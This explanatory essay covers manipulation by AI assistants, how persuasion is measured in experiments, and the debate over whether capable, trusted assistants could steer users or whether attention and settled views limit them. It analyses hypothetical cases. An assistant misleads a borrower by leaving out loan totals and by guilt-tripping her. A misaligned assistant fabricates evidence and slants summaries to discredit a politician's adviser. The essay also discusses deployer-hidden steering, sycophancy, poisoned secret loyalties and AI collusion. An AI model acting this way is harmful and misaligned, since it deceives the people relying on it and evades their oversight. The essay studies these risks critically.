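# Manipulation by Trusted AI Assistants, and How Persuasion Risk Changes with Model Capability

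## Persuasion, manipulation and how they are measured

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are programs that converse in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. People ask assistants for facts, advice and comfort, and some assistants keep notes on conversations to use in later ones. Researchers want to know whether assistants could manipulate the people who rely on them, and whether the danger grows as the models improve. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk on the work of the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines influence broadly as an AI system convincing someone to do, believe or feel something that they otherwise would not have. Persuasion and manipulation are narrower concepts.

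Suppose a woman needs £6,000 to replace her car. She has talked to the same assistant for eight months, and it has stored what she told it. She has about £300 left at the end of most months, and her hours at work vary. One evening in March her old car broke down, and she was ashamed that she could not collect her daughter. A lender has offered her the money at £140 a month for five years (£8,400 in all) or £205 a month for three years (£7,380). She asks the assistant whether to take the five-year loan, and it advises her to take it.

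It could use rational persuasion. It would set out both totals, note that the longer loan costs £1,020 more, and argue that the lower payment is worth the extra money because she might be unable to pay £205 after a bad month at work. She can check the arithmetic and disagree about how much that safety is worth to her.

The assistant could also deceive her. It could crudely claim that the two loans cost about the same in the end. More subtly, it could tell her only true things, such as that the five-year loan has the lower monthly payment, that it fits easily within her £300, and that the money would arrive by Friday. If it leaves out the totals, she comes away believing that she has picked the cheaper loan. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real recent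 crashes.

The assistant could also manipulate her without deceiving her. It could begin its reply with the evening in March, ask how her daughter would feel if it happened again, and urge her to settle the matter tonight. She may end up with no false belief about the loan, but the reply gives her no information about whether the loan is a good one. If the reply works, it is because she wants to be rid of a bad feeling.

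Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means, so every one of these replies is an attempt at it. Some philosophers reserve the word for fair means. The wider usage follows El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, led by researchers at Google DeepMind, counts as persuasion any shaping of belief or action that a person could at least in theory resist. This excludes coercion, which works by threats. The paper defines rational persuasion as supplying relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it, though philosophers disagree over whether it must also be intentional. In the paper's definition, manipulative output exploits cognitive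 biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is causing someone to hold a false belief, through false statements or a misleading selection of true ones. Both El-Sayed and colleagues and Carroll and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation.

The boundaries of these definitions are unclear. Many writers add that manipulation is hidden, and Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably a requirement, because someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they willingly go along with it and coerced if they don't assent. Guilt trips are hard to fit into that view. The woman with the loan, for example, may see exactly what the talk of her daughter is doing and give in anyway. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on how the law should define AI manipulation, uses guilt trips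 to argue that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but sometimes fails. Conversely, a graphic picture on a cigarette packet gives most smokers no new information, yet it is not obviously manipulative. Real conversations also mix persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body.

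### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Suppose the guilt-laden reply persuades her to take the five-year loan, her employer cuts her hours that winter, and the lower payment saves her from default. El-Sayed and colleagues would still say that the reply harmed her. They distinguish process harm, which is the damage manipulation does to a person's autonomy or reasoning whatever happens next, from outcome harm, which comes from the belief or action that results. Philosophers call manipulation a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it counts against an act even when another consideration outweighs it.

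Fair persuasion can still lead to outcome harm. In one of the paper's examples, someone hears good reasons for giving a child a nutritious meal but cannot know that the child is allergic to an ingredient. On this account, rational persuasion carries no process harm as long as the listener can follow it. An argument in jargon that the listener cannot understand counts as manipulation disguised as rational persuasion.

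Some people will deny that reaching a good result through a psychological shortcut does any harm. Carroll and colleagues discuss organ donation, where changing the default on a form changes how many people register, largely because people tend to leave defaults alone. One can call this beneficial manipulation, or object that it still overrides people's deliberation.

The choice between the two harms affects what a regulator or developer looks for. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, points out that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A developer testing a model before release has no such outcomes to examine, only the model's behaviour. Outcomes also vary from person to person. Advice to count calories may help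 one user and endanger another who is already underweight. Experimenters also cannot ethically inflict serious harm on volunteers to measure it, so the outcomes in these studies tend to be small stand-ins, such as giving up part of a bonus payment.

### What sets an assistant apart from an advertisement

Unlike an advertisement, which is finished before anyone sees it, an assistant's reply can respond to what the user has just said. If the woman writes that £8,400 sounds like a lot of money, the next message can address that worry. El-Sayed and colleagues regard this two-way exchange as one reason why conversational AI poses a new kind of risk. They also note that no human reviews most of the conversations. A regulator can check an advertisement much more easily than millions of private chats.

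Memory adds to this. It consists of text or notes from earlier conversations that the software includes in the model's input for a new reply. This makes personalisation possible, which means adapting a message to what is known about its recipient. Long contact also allows persuasion in steps too small to notice. El-Sayed and colleagues see little process harm in personalisation as such. Any competent adviser would take account of the woman's irregular hours, but the notes that record them also mention the evening in March.

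Post-training, the training that follows a model's learning to predict text, shapes how it behaves with users. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's replies and further training makes the kinds they rate well more common. People may approve of a reply because it is right, but also because it sounds authoritative or flatters them. Training on their judgements can therefore produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, even if nobody at the company wanted it. Post-training can also aim at persuasion directly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict how much a reply would persuade the person in the conversation. At each turn, they generated at least twelve candidate replies and sent the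 one with the highest prediction.

Finally, a third party may influence what an assistant says. The deployer is the company or person that configures an assistant and offers it to users. It usually configures the assistant through a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally never sees. Most of these instructions are routine, such as keeping replies short or sticking to questions about banking. But a deployer that earns commission on five-year loans could add a line telling the model to favour them. That would be hidden steering, which means pushing a user towards a view or choice during ordinary use without disclosing the aim. The woman thinks she is asking her own adviser, whereas people who see an advertisement generally know that somebody is selling something.

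### How an experiment measures persuasion

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from randomised experiments that share a design. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a typical example. Participants first rated their agreement with a policy statement on three scales from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. Software then randomly assigned each participant to a text conversation with a persuader or to a control conversation. Afterwards, participants answered the same questions.

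Random assignment matters because people who choose to discuss immigration with a chatbot may differ from people who do not. It makes the groups alike on average before the conversation, so any later difference between them comes from either the conversation or chance. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance.

The control conversation helps researchers account for other reasons people's answers might change. People often answer somewhat differently when a researcher asks the same question twice, and a pleasant chat about anything might make them more agreeable. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the control group talked to an AI model about a neutral, non-political topic. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a study of hostility between American Democrats and Republicans, had its control group debate whether cats or dogs are better, using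 the same interface and model for the same five minutes, so that only the topic differed.

Here is the arithmetic with invented numbers. The group that talks to the persuader moves from an average agreement of 40 to 52. The control group moves from 40 to 42. Then

effect = (52 − 40) − (42 − 40) = 12 − 2 = 10 percentage points.

The control group's two points would have appeared without any persuasion, so they don't count toward the persuader's effect. Percentage points (pp) here are points on the agreement scale, so an effect of 10 pp does not mean that one person in ten changed their mind.

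Some researchers report effects in standard deviations instead, and *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, gives both a raw and a standardised figure. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. If it is 25 points, the invented effect of 10 pp is 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4 standard deviations. The same effect becomes about 0.67 with a standard deviation of 15. Standardising lets researchers compare results from different scales, but the result then depends on how much participants' answers varied. Either figure usually comes with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study.

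Results from different studies are comparable only if the studies used similar control groups. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, the control group had no conversation and instead turned over information cards that favoured one side. The design therefore measures the effect of a conversation beyond that of one-sided reading, which is a stricter test than using a chat about pets as the control. Akbulut and colleagues also report a different quantity, the odds ratio. If 30 people in 100 sign a petition after talking to the model, the odds of signing are 30 to 70. If 20 in 100 sign after reading the cards, the odds are 20 to 80. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.7.

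We could learn little about the woman and her loan from the invented 10 pp alone. Everyone in the group might have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of them might have moved by 50 while the rest stayed where they were, and some may have moved the other way. An experiment of this kind can't show what a particular participant would have answered after the other conversation, because each participant has only one.

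Agreeing with a statement is also different from acting on it, so researchers who care about action have to measure it directly. Akbulut and colleagues invited people to sign a petition or give up bonus money for a cause. (The petition and the charity were fictitious, which participants learned afterwards.) In one of their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues let people donate any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children, so one percentage point in that experiment equals one penny per person. The second set of questions comes minutes after the conversation, and only a later survey of the same people can show whether the change lasted. Even then the setting is artificial, because participants are paid and somebody else arranged the conversation. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, which presents the Google DeepMind research to a general audience, cautions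 that behaviour in a controlled laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

### Propensity and efficacy

Such an experiment measures only efficacy, which is how far an attempt changes beliefs or behaviour. Harm also depends on propensity, which is how often a model attempts manipulation or persuasion in a given setting. A model that could talk almost anyone into a bad loan does no harm of this kind if it never tries. Efficacy tests may also make a model look harmless because its attempts fail, even though it tries constantly and may later succeed with a user.

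Akbulut and colleagues use propensity as a proxy for process harm and efficacy as a proxy for outcome harm. They measure propensity as the share of a model's replies that contain at least one of eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. A second language model labels the replies, and the researchers checked its labels against human ones. They measured propensity under two system prompts. One gave the model a covert goal and told it to use manipulative cues. The other gave it the covert goal without the instruction to use cues, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. A propensity figure is hard to interpret without knowing which prompt was used. It also depends on the list of cues. The loan reply that was literally true but misled by leaving out the totals contains none of the eight and would score zero.

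Persuasion attempts are easier to study than their effects, and for some topics only attempts can be studied ethically. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2025) tested whether models would argue for such things as joining a terrorist group, which researchers could not ethically try on real people. One model argued, a second played the user, and a third judged whether each message was a persuasion attempt, "regardless of the attempt's success". A simulated user is good enough for this purpose because nobody has to be persuaded, but it is much less suitable for measuring efficacy. Gausen points out that the force of an argument depends on who reads it, what they already believed and the context, and therefore regards randomised trials with people as the gold standard.

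Even a trial with people does not by itself separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of argument. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because a conversation full of guilt-tripping and false urgency may also contain decent arguments, and the change in a participant's answers reflects both. To find out how much of the change the guilt-tripping produced, an experimenter would have to vary it at random and keep the arguments the same.

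## The case that a trusted assistant could manipulate its users

Most experiments on AI persuasion give participants a few minutes with a system they have no particular reason to trust. The writers who worry most about AI manipulation instead imagine an assistant that someone has consulted for months and that has usually been right. The argument below combines points from several of these writers, none of whom gives it in exactly this form.

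1. The assistant knows the user. It holds information about their worries, money, work and relationships, and it can learn which kinds of argument have moved them before.
2. It has earned trust by being right, especially on everyday matters where the user could check.
3. It filters what the user sees. It summarises news, documents and messages, and leaves things out.
4. Its conversations are private, so no journalist, regulator or friend comes across a misleading answer and objects.
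5. It has many chances to repeat a claim, over weeks and in different forms.
6. Distrusting it is costly, because it is useful. People who check everything it tells them, or give it up, fall behind people who don't.

Therefore, if the assistant's advice favors a goal the user doesn't share, on a question the user can't easily check, the user will often follow the advice and probably won't notice the bias.

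The conclusion is conditional, and whether any existing assistant steers its users is a separate empirical question. The premises are empirical too, though some are much easier to check than others. Anyone can find out whether a product stores notes on its users, whether it summarises their news and who can read the transcripts. The answers differ between products and between people, and someone who only asks for recipes is hardly exposed. The psychological claims are harder to check. Knowing more about someone may not make an assistant better at persuading them, correct answers about train times may not make people believe it about loans, and repetition may bore them. The claim that careful users fall behind is a prediction about competition, and nobody can settle it by inspecting the software.

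### From propaganda tools to personal advisers

The early version of the argument was mostly about propaganda. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, listed chatbots as one of six kinds of persuasion tool, along with recommendation algorithms that choose people's news and software that coaches a human persuader. He feared that ideological movements would use such tools on their own members as well as on outsiders, making ideologies spread more easily and harder to leave. Two of his ideas remain in the later argument. He thought biased selection of news was a much bigger problem than fake news, and he expected software to learn from millions of conversations what persuades each kind of person, which no human persuader could do. He expected progress to be slow, defences to improve, and society's collective reasoning to deteriorate, though not massively.

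In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes (2021) argued that friends and spouses probably influence people far more than strangers do. She accepted that short political appeals achieve little, and that evolution should have made people hard for untrusted strangers to manipulate. No campaign can give every voter as much personal attention as a friend or spouse does, but an AI system could. In her "assistant bot" scenario, a system gives users correct and relevant information about daily life, where they know the true answer. They come to expect it to be more reliable than their friends on questions where they don't know the answer. They let it filter what they read, for example through personalised news summaries, and become locked in to the product.

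Barnes estimated a 30% chance that, with roughly $100 million of dedicated effort, such an assistant would become technically possible at least a year before AI systems could make long-range strategic plans. She called her numbers "very made-up". She also guessed that persuasion, apart from the general difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people intend, was about a tenth as large a threat as the standard scenarios in which that difficulty leads to disaster.

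Users who find an assistant reliable on questions they can check tend to trust it on questions they can't. They do this out of habit rather than logic, and the habit is often sensible, as when we trust a mechanic who has fixed the car before. But a good record is mainly evidence of competence, and weaker evidence of whose interests the adviser serves. A financial adviser on commission can be right about every tax deadline and still recommend a pension that is wrong for the client.

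Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who works on augmented reality, describes a conversation between an AI and a user as a control system in *The Manipulation Problem* (2023). The AI tries to influence the user, senses the reaction, adjusts its tactics to increase the effect, and repeats. He compares this to a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature and turns the heating up or down to reach the temperature the homeowner set. In the manipulative version, the user takes the place of the house, the user's reactions replace the thermometer reading, and a company or state sets the target.

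In the car-loan example, the assistant's target might be to get the woman to sign for five years. When she hesitates over the total, the assistant drops the subject and mentions how tight the higher monthly payment would be in a bad month. If she doesn't warm to this, it tries something else. Rosenberg expects such systems to also store what they learn, such as whether a user responds best to facts, emotional appeals or appeals to their insecurities. In *Agents of manipulation the real AI risk*, published in VentureBeat, he writes that a personal assistant could know more about its user than any human ever has. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) extends the same loop to glasses that alter what the wearer sees and hears.

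A designer could build a tighter loop between observing users and influencing them, but how strong its effect would be is unknown. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) explicitly treats the loop as a hypothesis about design and reports no comparison of effects. The thermostat comparison also overstates what a chatbot can observe, since a thermometer measures the temperature, whereas a chatbot receives only what the user types. As Barnes pointed out, what people profess just after someone has tried to persuade them may differ from what they believe. A system that adjusts to their replies could become very good at getting them to agree in the chat and no better at changing what they do next week.

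### The politician and the adviser

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post from January 2026, states the argument most fully. Misaligned AIs pursue goals their makers or users did not intend. The author had run tabletop exercises based on *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress, and thought most players underestimated how persuasive the AIs in the exercises would be. At the relevant point in the exercise, these AIs are far more capable than present ones. They outperform people at every remote job and speed up AI research a hundredfold.

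The post opens with an AI assistant trying to convince a busy politician that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. The assistant has a good record. It once warned about an infrastructure bill, but the politician ignored the warning, and the state spent $40 million on emergency repairs while the politician's approval rating fell. The assistant then spent hours helping to repair the damage.

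The assistant now raises a concern about the adviser in its usual helpful tone. Over the next month, more evidence arrives. The chief of staff remarks that the adviser has been absent and has left much of his work to his own AI. A think-tank report fabricated by AI appears to show that his foreign-policy advice has often been wrong. Constituents' emails, some real and some synthetic, express anger about the issue the adviser said to ignore. When the politician asks for the case against the accusation, the assistant gives the weakest counterarguments available. The politician may agonise over the decision, or may barely think about it because the assistant has told them many surprising things that turned out to be true.

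The example is persuasive largely because the sources look independent but aren't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the politician initially thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the adviser is disloyal, and that each report is four times as likely to appear if he is disloyal as if he is loyal. Three independent reports multiply the odds of 1 to 99 by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which raises the probability to about 39%. If all three repeat a single source, they count as one report, and the probability is only about 4%. If the assistant would have made the accusation whether or not it was true, the reports shouldn't change the politician's estimate at all.

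The fabricated report and the synthetic emails are lies, so the example doesn't show that an assistant could manipulate someone without lying. The post's author suspects that it often could, by highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest, but admits to not having strongly justified this. For example, suppose the adviser made forty recommendations in ten years and ten turned out badly. The assistant brings up six of the ten when the politician is deciding whether to keep him. The politician can check all six and will find them accurate, which may even increase their trust in the assistant. To notice that the assistant has been selective, they would have to ask about the other thirty-four recommendations, but they have been relying on the assistant to tell them what is worth asking about.

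Selecting true facts to mislead someone works only if enough true facts point the wrong way. An assistant trying to discredit an adviser with a spotless record would have little to select. Selection also works much less well on people who suspect it. We are sceptical of a prosecutor's opening speech because we know the prosecutor chooses what to include. Users won't apply the same scepticism to a trusted assistant as long as they think of it as a neutral summariser.

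The author also sees limits to what such systems could make people believe. They could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", a little outside the range of ideas that people around them take seriously. They could not necessarily convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3, and the author doubts that an AI system would need to. Distrust of a colleague, for example, fits easily with a politician's other beliefs, and hardly anyone could refute it by direct observation. It could matter a great deal if the colleague was the only person urging caution about the AI.

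### Why usefulness makes distrust costly

The 2026 post argues that politicians will usually have an interest in believing the assistant, so the common picture of persuasion as a salesman working on a reluctant customer doesn't fit. An official who verifies every summary works more slowly than a rival who doesn't, and may lose to them. In VentureBeat's *What if the real risk of AI isn't deepfakes but daily whispers*, Rosenberg similarly argues that AI glasses and earbuds will spread quickly because people without them will feel at a disadvantage, and that users will trust the devices' useful advice more than they should. Users may then not notice when a device stops assisting them and starts influencing them for someone else.

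The obvious answer is that people can check the assistant's advice only on important decisions. They can accept its restaurant suggestions but get a second opinion before dismissing a colleague of twenty years. The politician can recognize the important decisions without knowing which claims the assistant has slanted, and there are fewer of them to check. The post's reply is that people facing hard decisions turn to the adviser who has proved most capable, which here is the assistant. I think this is true of many people under pressure, but it is a bad procedure, and an office could change it. Requiring two human sources before a dismissal would cause very little delay.

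A commenter under the post argued that the danger it describes comes from the temptation to defer to very competent systems and has little to do with persuasive skill. The post's author largely agreed, replying that the persuasion might not need to be especially good if the system had earned enough trust and controlled enough information. If this is right, a model could become more dangerous as it becomes more capable at its job, even if its arguments are no more persuasive to people who don't already trust it.

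### Whose aims the advice serves

The assistant's advice might be biased because the system pursues aims of its own. The politician's assistant, for example, might seek power in general, and the adviser might be in its way. People might also bias the advice. A developer could do so in training, a deployer through its instructions to the model, and a government by pressuring either. The 2026 post allows for both possibilities, since it also describes a foreign state that corrupts a model's training data to give it a secret loyalty.

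The second version doesn't require the system to want anything, just as Rosenberg's thermostat doesn't want a particular temperature. An article in the Daily Maverick gives the everyday example of a nurse who has told her employer's AI platform about her poor sleep, her burnout and the cost of her divorce. When her short-staffed hospital offers extra shifts at a reduced rate, she asks the chatbot whether to take them. The chatbot has information that would support either answer, but her employer, which pays for the platform, would prefer that she take them.

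Barnes imagined subtler pressure from governments. In her middle scenario, states mostly keep assistants from voicing opinions on controversial subjects, but gently steer people on less central ones and filter the information they see. She thought the larger danger might come after engineers had solved alignment only in the narrow sense that systems did what their controllers wanted. Assistants can also develop a bias that nobody chose when companies train them on users' approval.

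The two versions call for different precautions. Disclosure rules and audits can uncover a commission on five-year loans, because it leaves a contract, a line in a system prompt and employees who know about it. An aim that arose in training may leave no such evidence. The commenter expected developers to stop their models from saying whatever they liked on the biggest issues. That control would reduce the danger from aims that arose in training, but it also makes arrangements like the loan commission possible.

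### Slow adoption, stubborn people and the truth

The 2026 post answers three objections. One is that governments will adopt AI too slowly for it to influence them. In response, the author cites the US Defense Secretary's announcement in January 2026 that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network, and a Canadian party leadership candidate whose campaign used ChatGPT to answer questions on Reddit. A reader added that police in the English West Midlands had banned visiting Israeli football fans partly because of a match that an AI system had invented. This was an error rather than manipulation, but it shows that officials relied on an AI claim no one had checked. These cases establish that AI has access to officials, but not that it filters most of what they see.

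Another objection is that people are stubborn, particularly about beliefs they have reasons to resist. The author replies with a list of things that shape belief, including a source's record, authority, the views of colleagues, repeated exposure, self-interest and identity. Most of these would favour a capable assistant whatever it claimed. It could present a proposal as good for the politician's constituents and re-election, and fit it to what the politician already thought. The author concedes that the assistant would find active efforts to verify its claims hardest to overcome. The list is plausible, but its factors aren't weighted, so we can't use it to judge whether a good record outweighs a strong prior belief, or whether people have enough attention to spare for the assistant's claims.

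The last objection is that the truth will come out because the people harmed by a lie will speak up. The accused adviser, for example, could defend himself to the politician in person. According to the post, his defence would probably count as one argument against many, and the assistant may already have summarised it unfairly. The post's historical example is the tobacco executives who kept maintaining that smoking was safe. This is not a very good parallel, because the executives had money at stake, while the politician gains nothing from being wrong about a loyal adviser, and the public did eventually learn that smoking kills.

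The commenter compared AI assistants to human advisers, which is a closer comparison. Technical experts often exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases, and democracies have survived them. The author replies that a human expert reaches few decision-makers, who still do most of their own thinking and hear from people who disagree. One AI model could advise the politician, the chief of staff and the think tank at once, and summarise the dissent for all of them. How well the comparison holds therefore depends on how many officials use the same model and how much of their reading they leave to it.

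### Would rival assistants expose each other?

If several companies offer equally capable assistants, users might be able to catch one assistant's lies by checking its advice with another. Ordinary users can already do this. The woman with the loan could paste her assistant's advice into a competitor's product and ask what it leaves out. The competitor's product could calculate the missing totals with simple arithmetic, and the competitor has no reason to protect the first company's commission.

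The politician's case is harder because the second assistant would need access to the adviser's real record. If it relied on the same fabricated report and synthetic emails, it could honestly reach the same false conclusion. It would also need a reason to object. The post's author thinks AI systems with different goals might still collude, though this is speculation about systems that don't yet exist. A tilt from one company would probably be absent from its competitors' products, but a government could impose one on every assistant in the country.

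Then the politician has to respond sensibly to the disagreement. They might investigate, but the author thinks they might just as easily dismiss it as a glitch, pick a favourite, or distrust every assistant and fall behind people who don't. Researchers have proposed a more orderly procedure, AI debate, in which two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. The author thinks it helps but isn't foolproof. In 2020, Kokotajlo had considered the same hope, that the truth would win more often if every side had powerful tools for argument. He thought this was possible but unlikely, because the internet had not had that effect.

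Barnes put more weight on timing. If people adopt assistants that reliably track the truth before powerful persuasive systems arrive, those assistants can filter out manipulation. If people adopt them afterwards, whoever controls the persuasive systems may be able to corrupt the effort to certify honest assistants. The 2026 post adds suggestions, such as giving AI systems with conflicting goals the means to report each other's lies, and avoiding large memory banks that many copies of one model share across a government.

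These writers offer arguments but no experiments. A useful experiment would use one assistant to secretly steer people, give a random half of them a second assistant from another company, and record how many consult it. A second assistant that users must choose to consult is little help to someone who suspects nothing, so the experiment should also test one that interrupts without being asked.

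## The case that attention and prior beliefs limit AI persuasion

In persuasion experiments, researchers usually pay participants to talk to a chatbot. Outside the laboratory, a persuader must first get people's attention, and people ignore most of the messages that reach them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that chatbots can change minds in conversation but calls this the easy part. He thinks getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

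Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, grants that the best models out-persuade expert humans in experiments, but finds no sign of this in elections or on social media. He calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer for a long conversation full of information and trust the chatbot by default. By contrast, a canvasser at the door gets a few seconds, and the person who answers may have voted the same way for thirty years.

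Attention matters so much because the steps of persuasion multiply. Roughly,

people persuaded = people contacted × share who engage × effect on those who engage × share of the effect that lasts.

Laboratory experiments ensure that nearly all participants engage with the message, then measure its effect on them. If only 2% of people engage outside the laboratory, even a perfect persuader can change at most two minds for every hundred people it contacts. A more capable model may have a larger effect on those who engage, but it cannot persuade people who delete the message unread. Rival messages also weaken the effect. Participants usually hear one side and answer questions within minutes, whereas voters later hear the other side from friends, the news and perhaps the other party's chatbot.

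### Settled views and self-interest

David Rand co-wrote research in which chatbots argued for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. The chatbots moved Canadians more than Americans. In 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, Rand suggests that this is because Americans already knew a lot about both candidates, while a Canadian campaign starts only shortly before the vote. The chatbots persuaded mainly by giving facts and arguments, and people who have already heard many of these respond less to new ones. The two countries differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive. A better test would give a random half of the participants a thorough briefing on the candidates before the conversation.

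Tadepalli also infers that participants in these studies don't hold their beliefs very strongly, since they were willing to take part. This is more doubtful, because people join paid survey panels for the money, which can motivate committed partisans too.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a narrower prediction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They object that participants in the usual tests lose nothing by being persuaded, or are asked to give a small sum to charity, which many people do anyway. The experiments in which models beat expert humans don't refute this prediction, because participants lost nothing by changing their opinion on a policy and gave up at most £1 by donating to charity.

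The prediction offers limited comfort even if it is true. Human fraudsters talk some people out of their savings, and a system that was only as persuasive could talk to thousands of people at once. Self-interest protects only people who can tell where their interest lies, so the woman who wrongly believes that the five-year car loan is cheaper has no reason to resist.

### What it costs to persuade a voter

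In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how much it costs to get people's attention. They began with experiments in which attention was guaranteed. In the first, 5,198 paid participants watched an unrelated video, watched a teacher's three-minute appeal to let undocumented immigrants pay the lower in-state rate for college, or discussed the policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The teacher and the chatbot each raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points of this remained five weeks later. In the second experiment, which covered three policies, a newer Claude model was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

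The researchers then asked what each method would cost a campaign. For the human appeal, they imagined running it as a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip. Campaign practitioners put the price at $50 per thousand showings, or 5 cents each. People pay less attention to an advertisement that interrupts a video than to one they are paid to watch, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the effect would survive. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used the lowest, which reduces the lasting effect from 5 pp to 0.05 pp, or one new supporter for every 2,000 showings:

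$0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100 per persuaded voter.

For the chatbot, they bought real advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to it. They spent $199.74 and got 55 people who typed at least one message, which comes to $3.63 each. Running the model cost another 5 cents per conversation. Here they assumed that the whole 5 pp would survive:

$3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74 per persuaded voter.

They repeated the exercise offering people $1 to talk to the chatbot, and again with recruits from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They also estimated how many people each method could persuade if a campaign used it as widely as possible.

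| Method | Cost per showing or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter | Estimated maximum gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 | 21,000 in a month |
| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 | no estimate |
| Chatbot, Meta users offered $1 | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 | 57,000 |
| Chatbot, Prolific users | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 | 5,500 |

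Simon, who cites the journal version of the paper, puts the cost of chatbots at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter. These figures make chatbots look cheaper than conventional campaigning, but the comparison depends on assuming that advertisements keep 1% of their experimental effect and chatbots keep all of it. If advertisements kept 14%, the median expert estimate, they would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Even with the 1% assumption, Google's price range of $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand showings would lower the advertisement's cost per persuaded voter from $100 to about $5 to $16.

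Some difference between the two methods is reasonable, since a person typing to a chatbot is paying attention and someone counted as watching an advertisement may not be. But Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that Prolific participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people recruited through Meta, so the full 5 pp probably overstates how persuasive the chatbot is. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who now supports a tuition policy, and the experiments didn't measure whether this changes anyone's vote.

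Recruitment is the main limit on the chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the $1 offer, only 73 (0.9%) wrote two or more messages. A model twice as persuasive would halve the cost per voter, but the campaign would still have to find people willing to talk to it.

### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterm elections, more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 elections, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). The estimate comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that finds such advertisements through news reports, AI disclaimers and its own viewing. The group warned in an earlier release, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), that its count was too low. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans,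 many of whom lost, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026).

Sceptics can fairly say that much AI content had no obvious effect, but most of the money spent on it bought airtime for conventional advertisements with AI-made pictures. In one, Democratic politicians in Greek armour hide inside a Trojan horse draped in a banner reading "DEFINITELY NOT COMMUNISM." *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Salon, 2026), by Wesleyan researchers, describes others in which AI only touched up the visuals. Such advertisements are very weak evidence about a chatbot that can respond to objections.

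The spending also doesn't mean that campaigns found AI especially persuasive, because they may be using it to cut production costs. IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) reports an ad maker's estimate that a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000. At that price, an advertisement is worth making even if it is slightly less persuasive. That may well be the case for AI advertisements, and a Dallas programmer told NHPR that he remembered thinking they looked fake but couldn't recall anything in them.

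Campaigns also used chatbots to text voters, which is closer to what the experiments tested. Tadepalli, citing CBS News, says that only 1.7% of the voters targeted in one campaign responded to the chatbot. At that rate, a campaign that texted 100,000 people would get 1,700 replies. Even if each conversation had the lasting 5-percentage-point effect that Chen and colleagues measured, the campaign would gain only 85 supporters.

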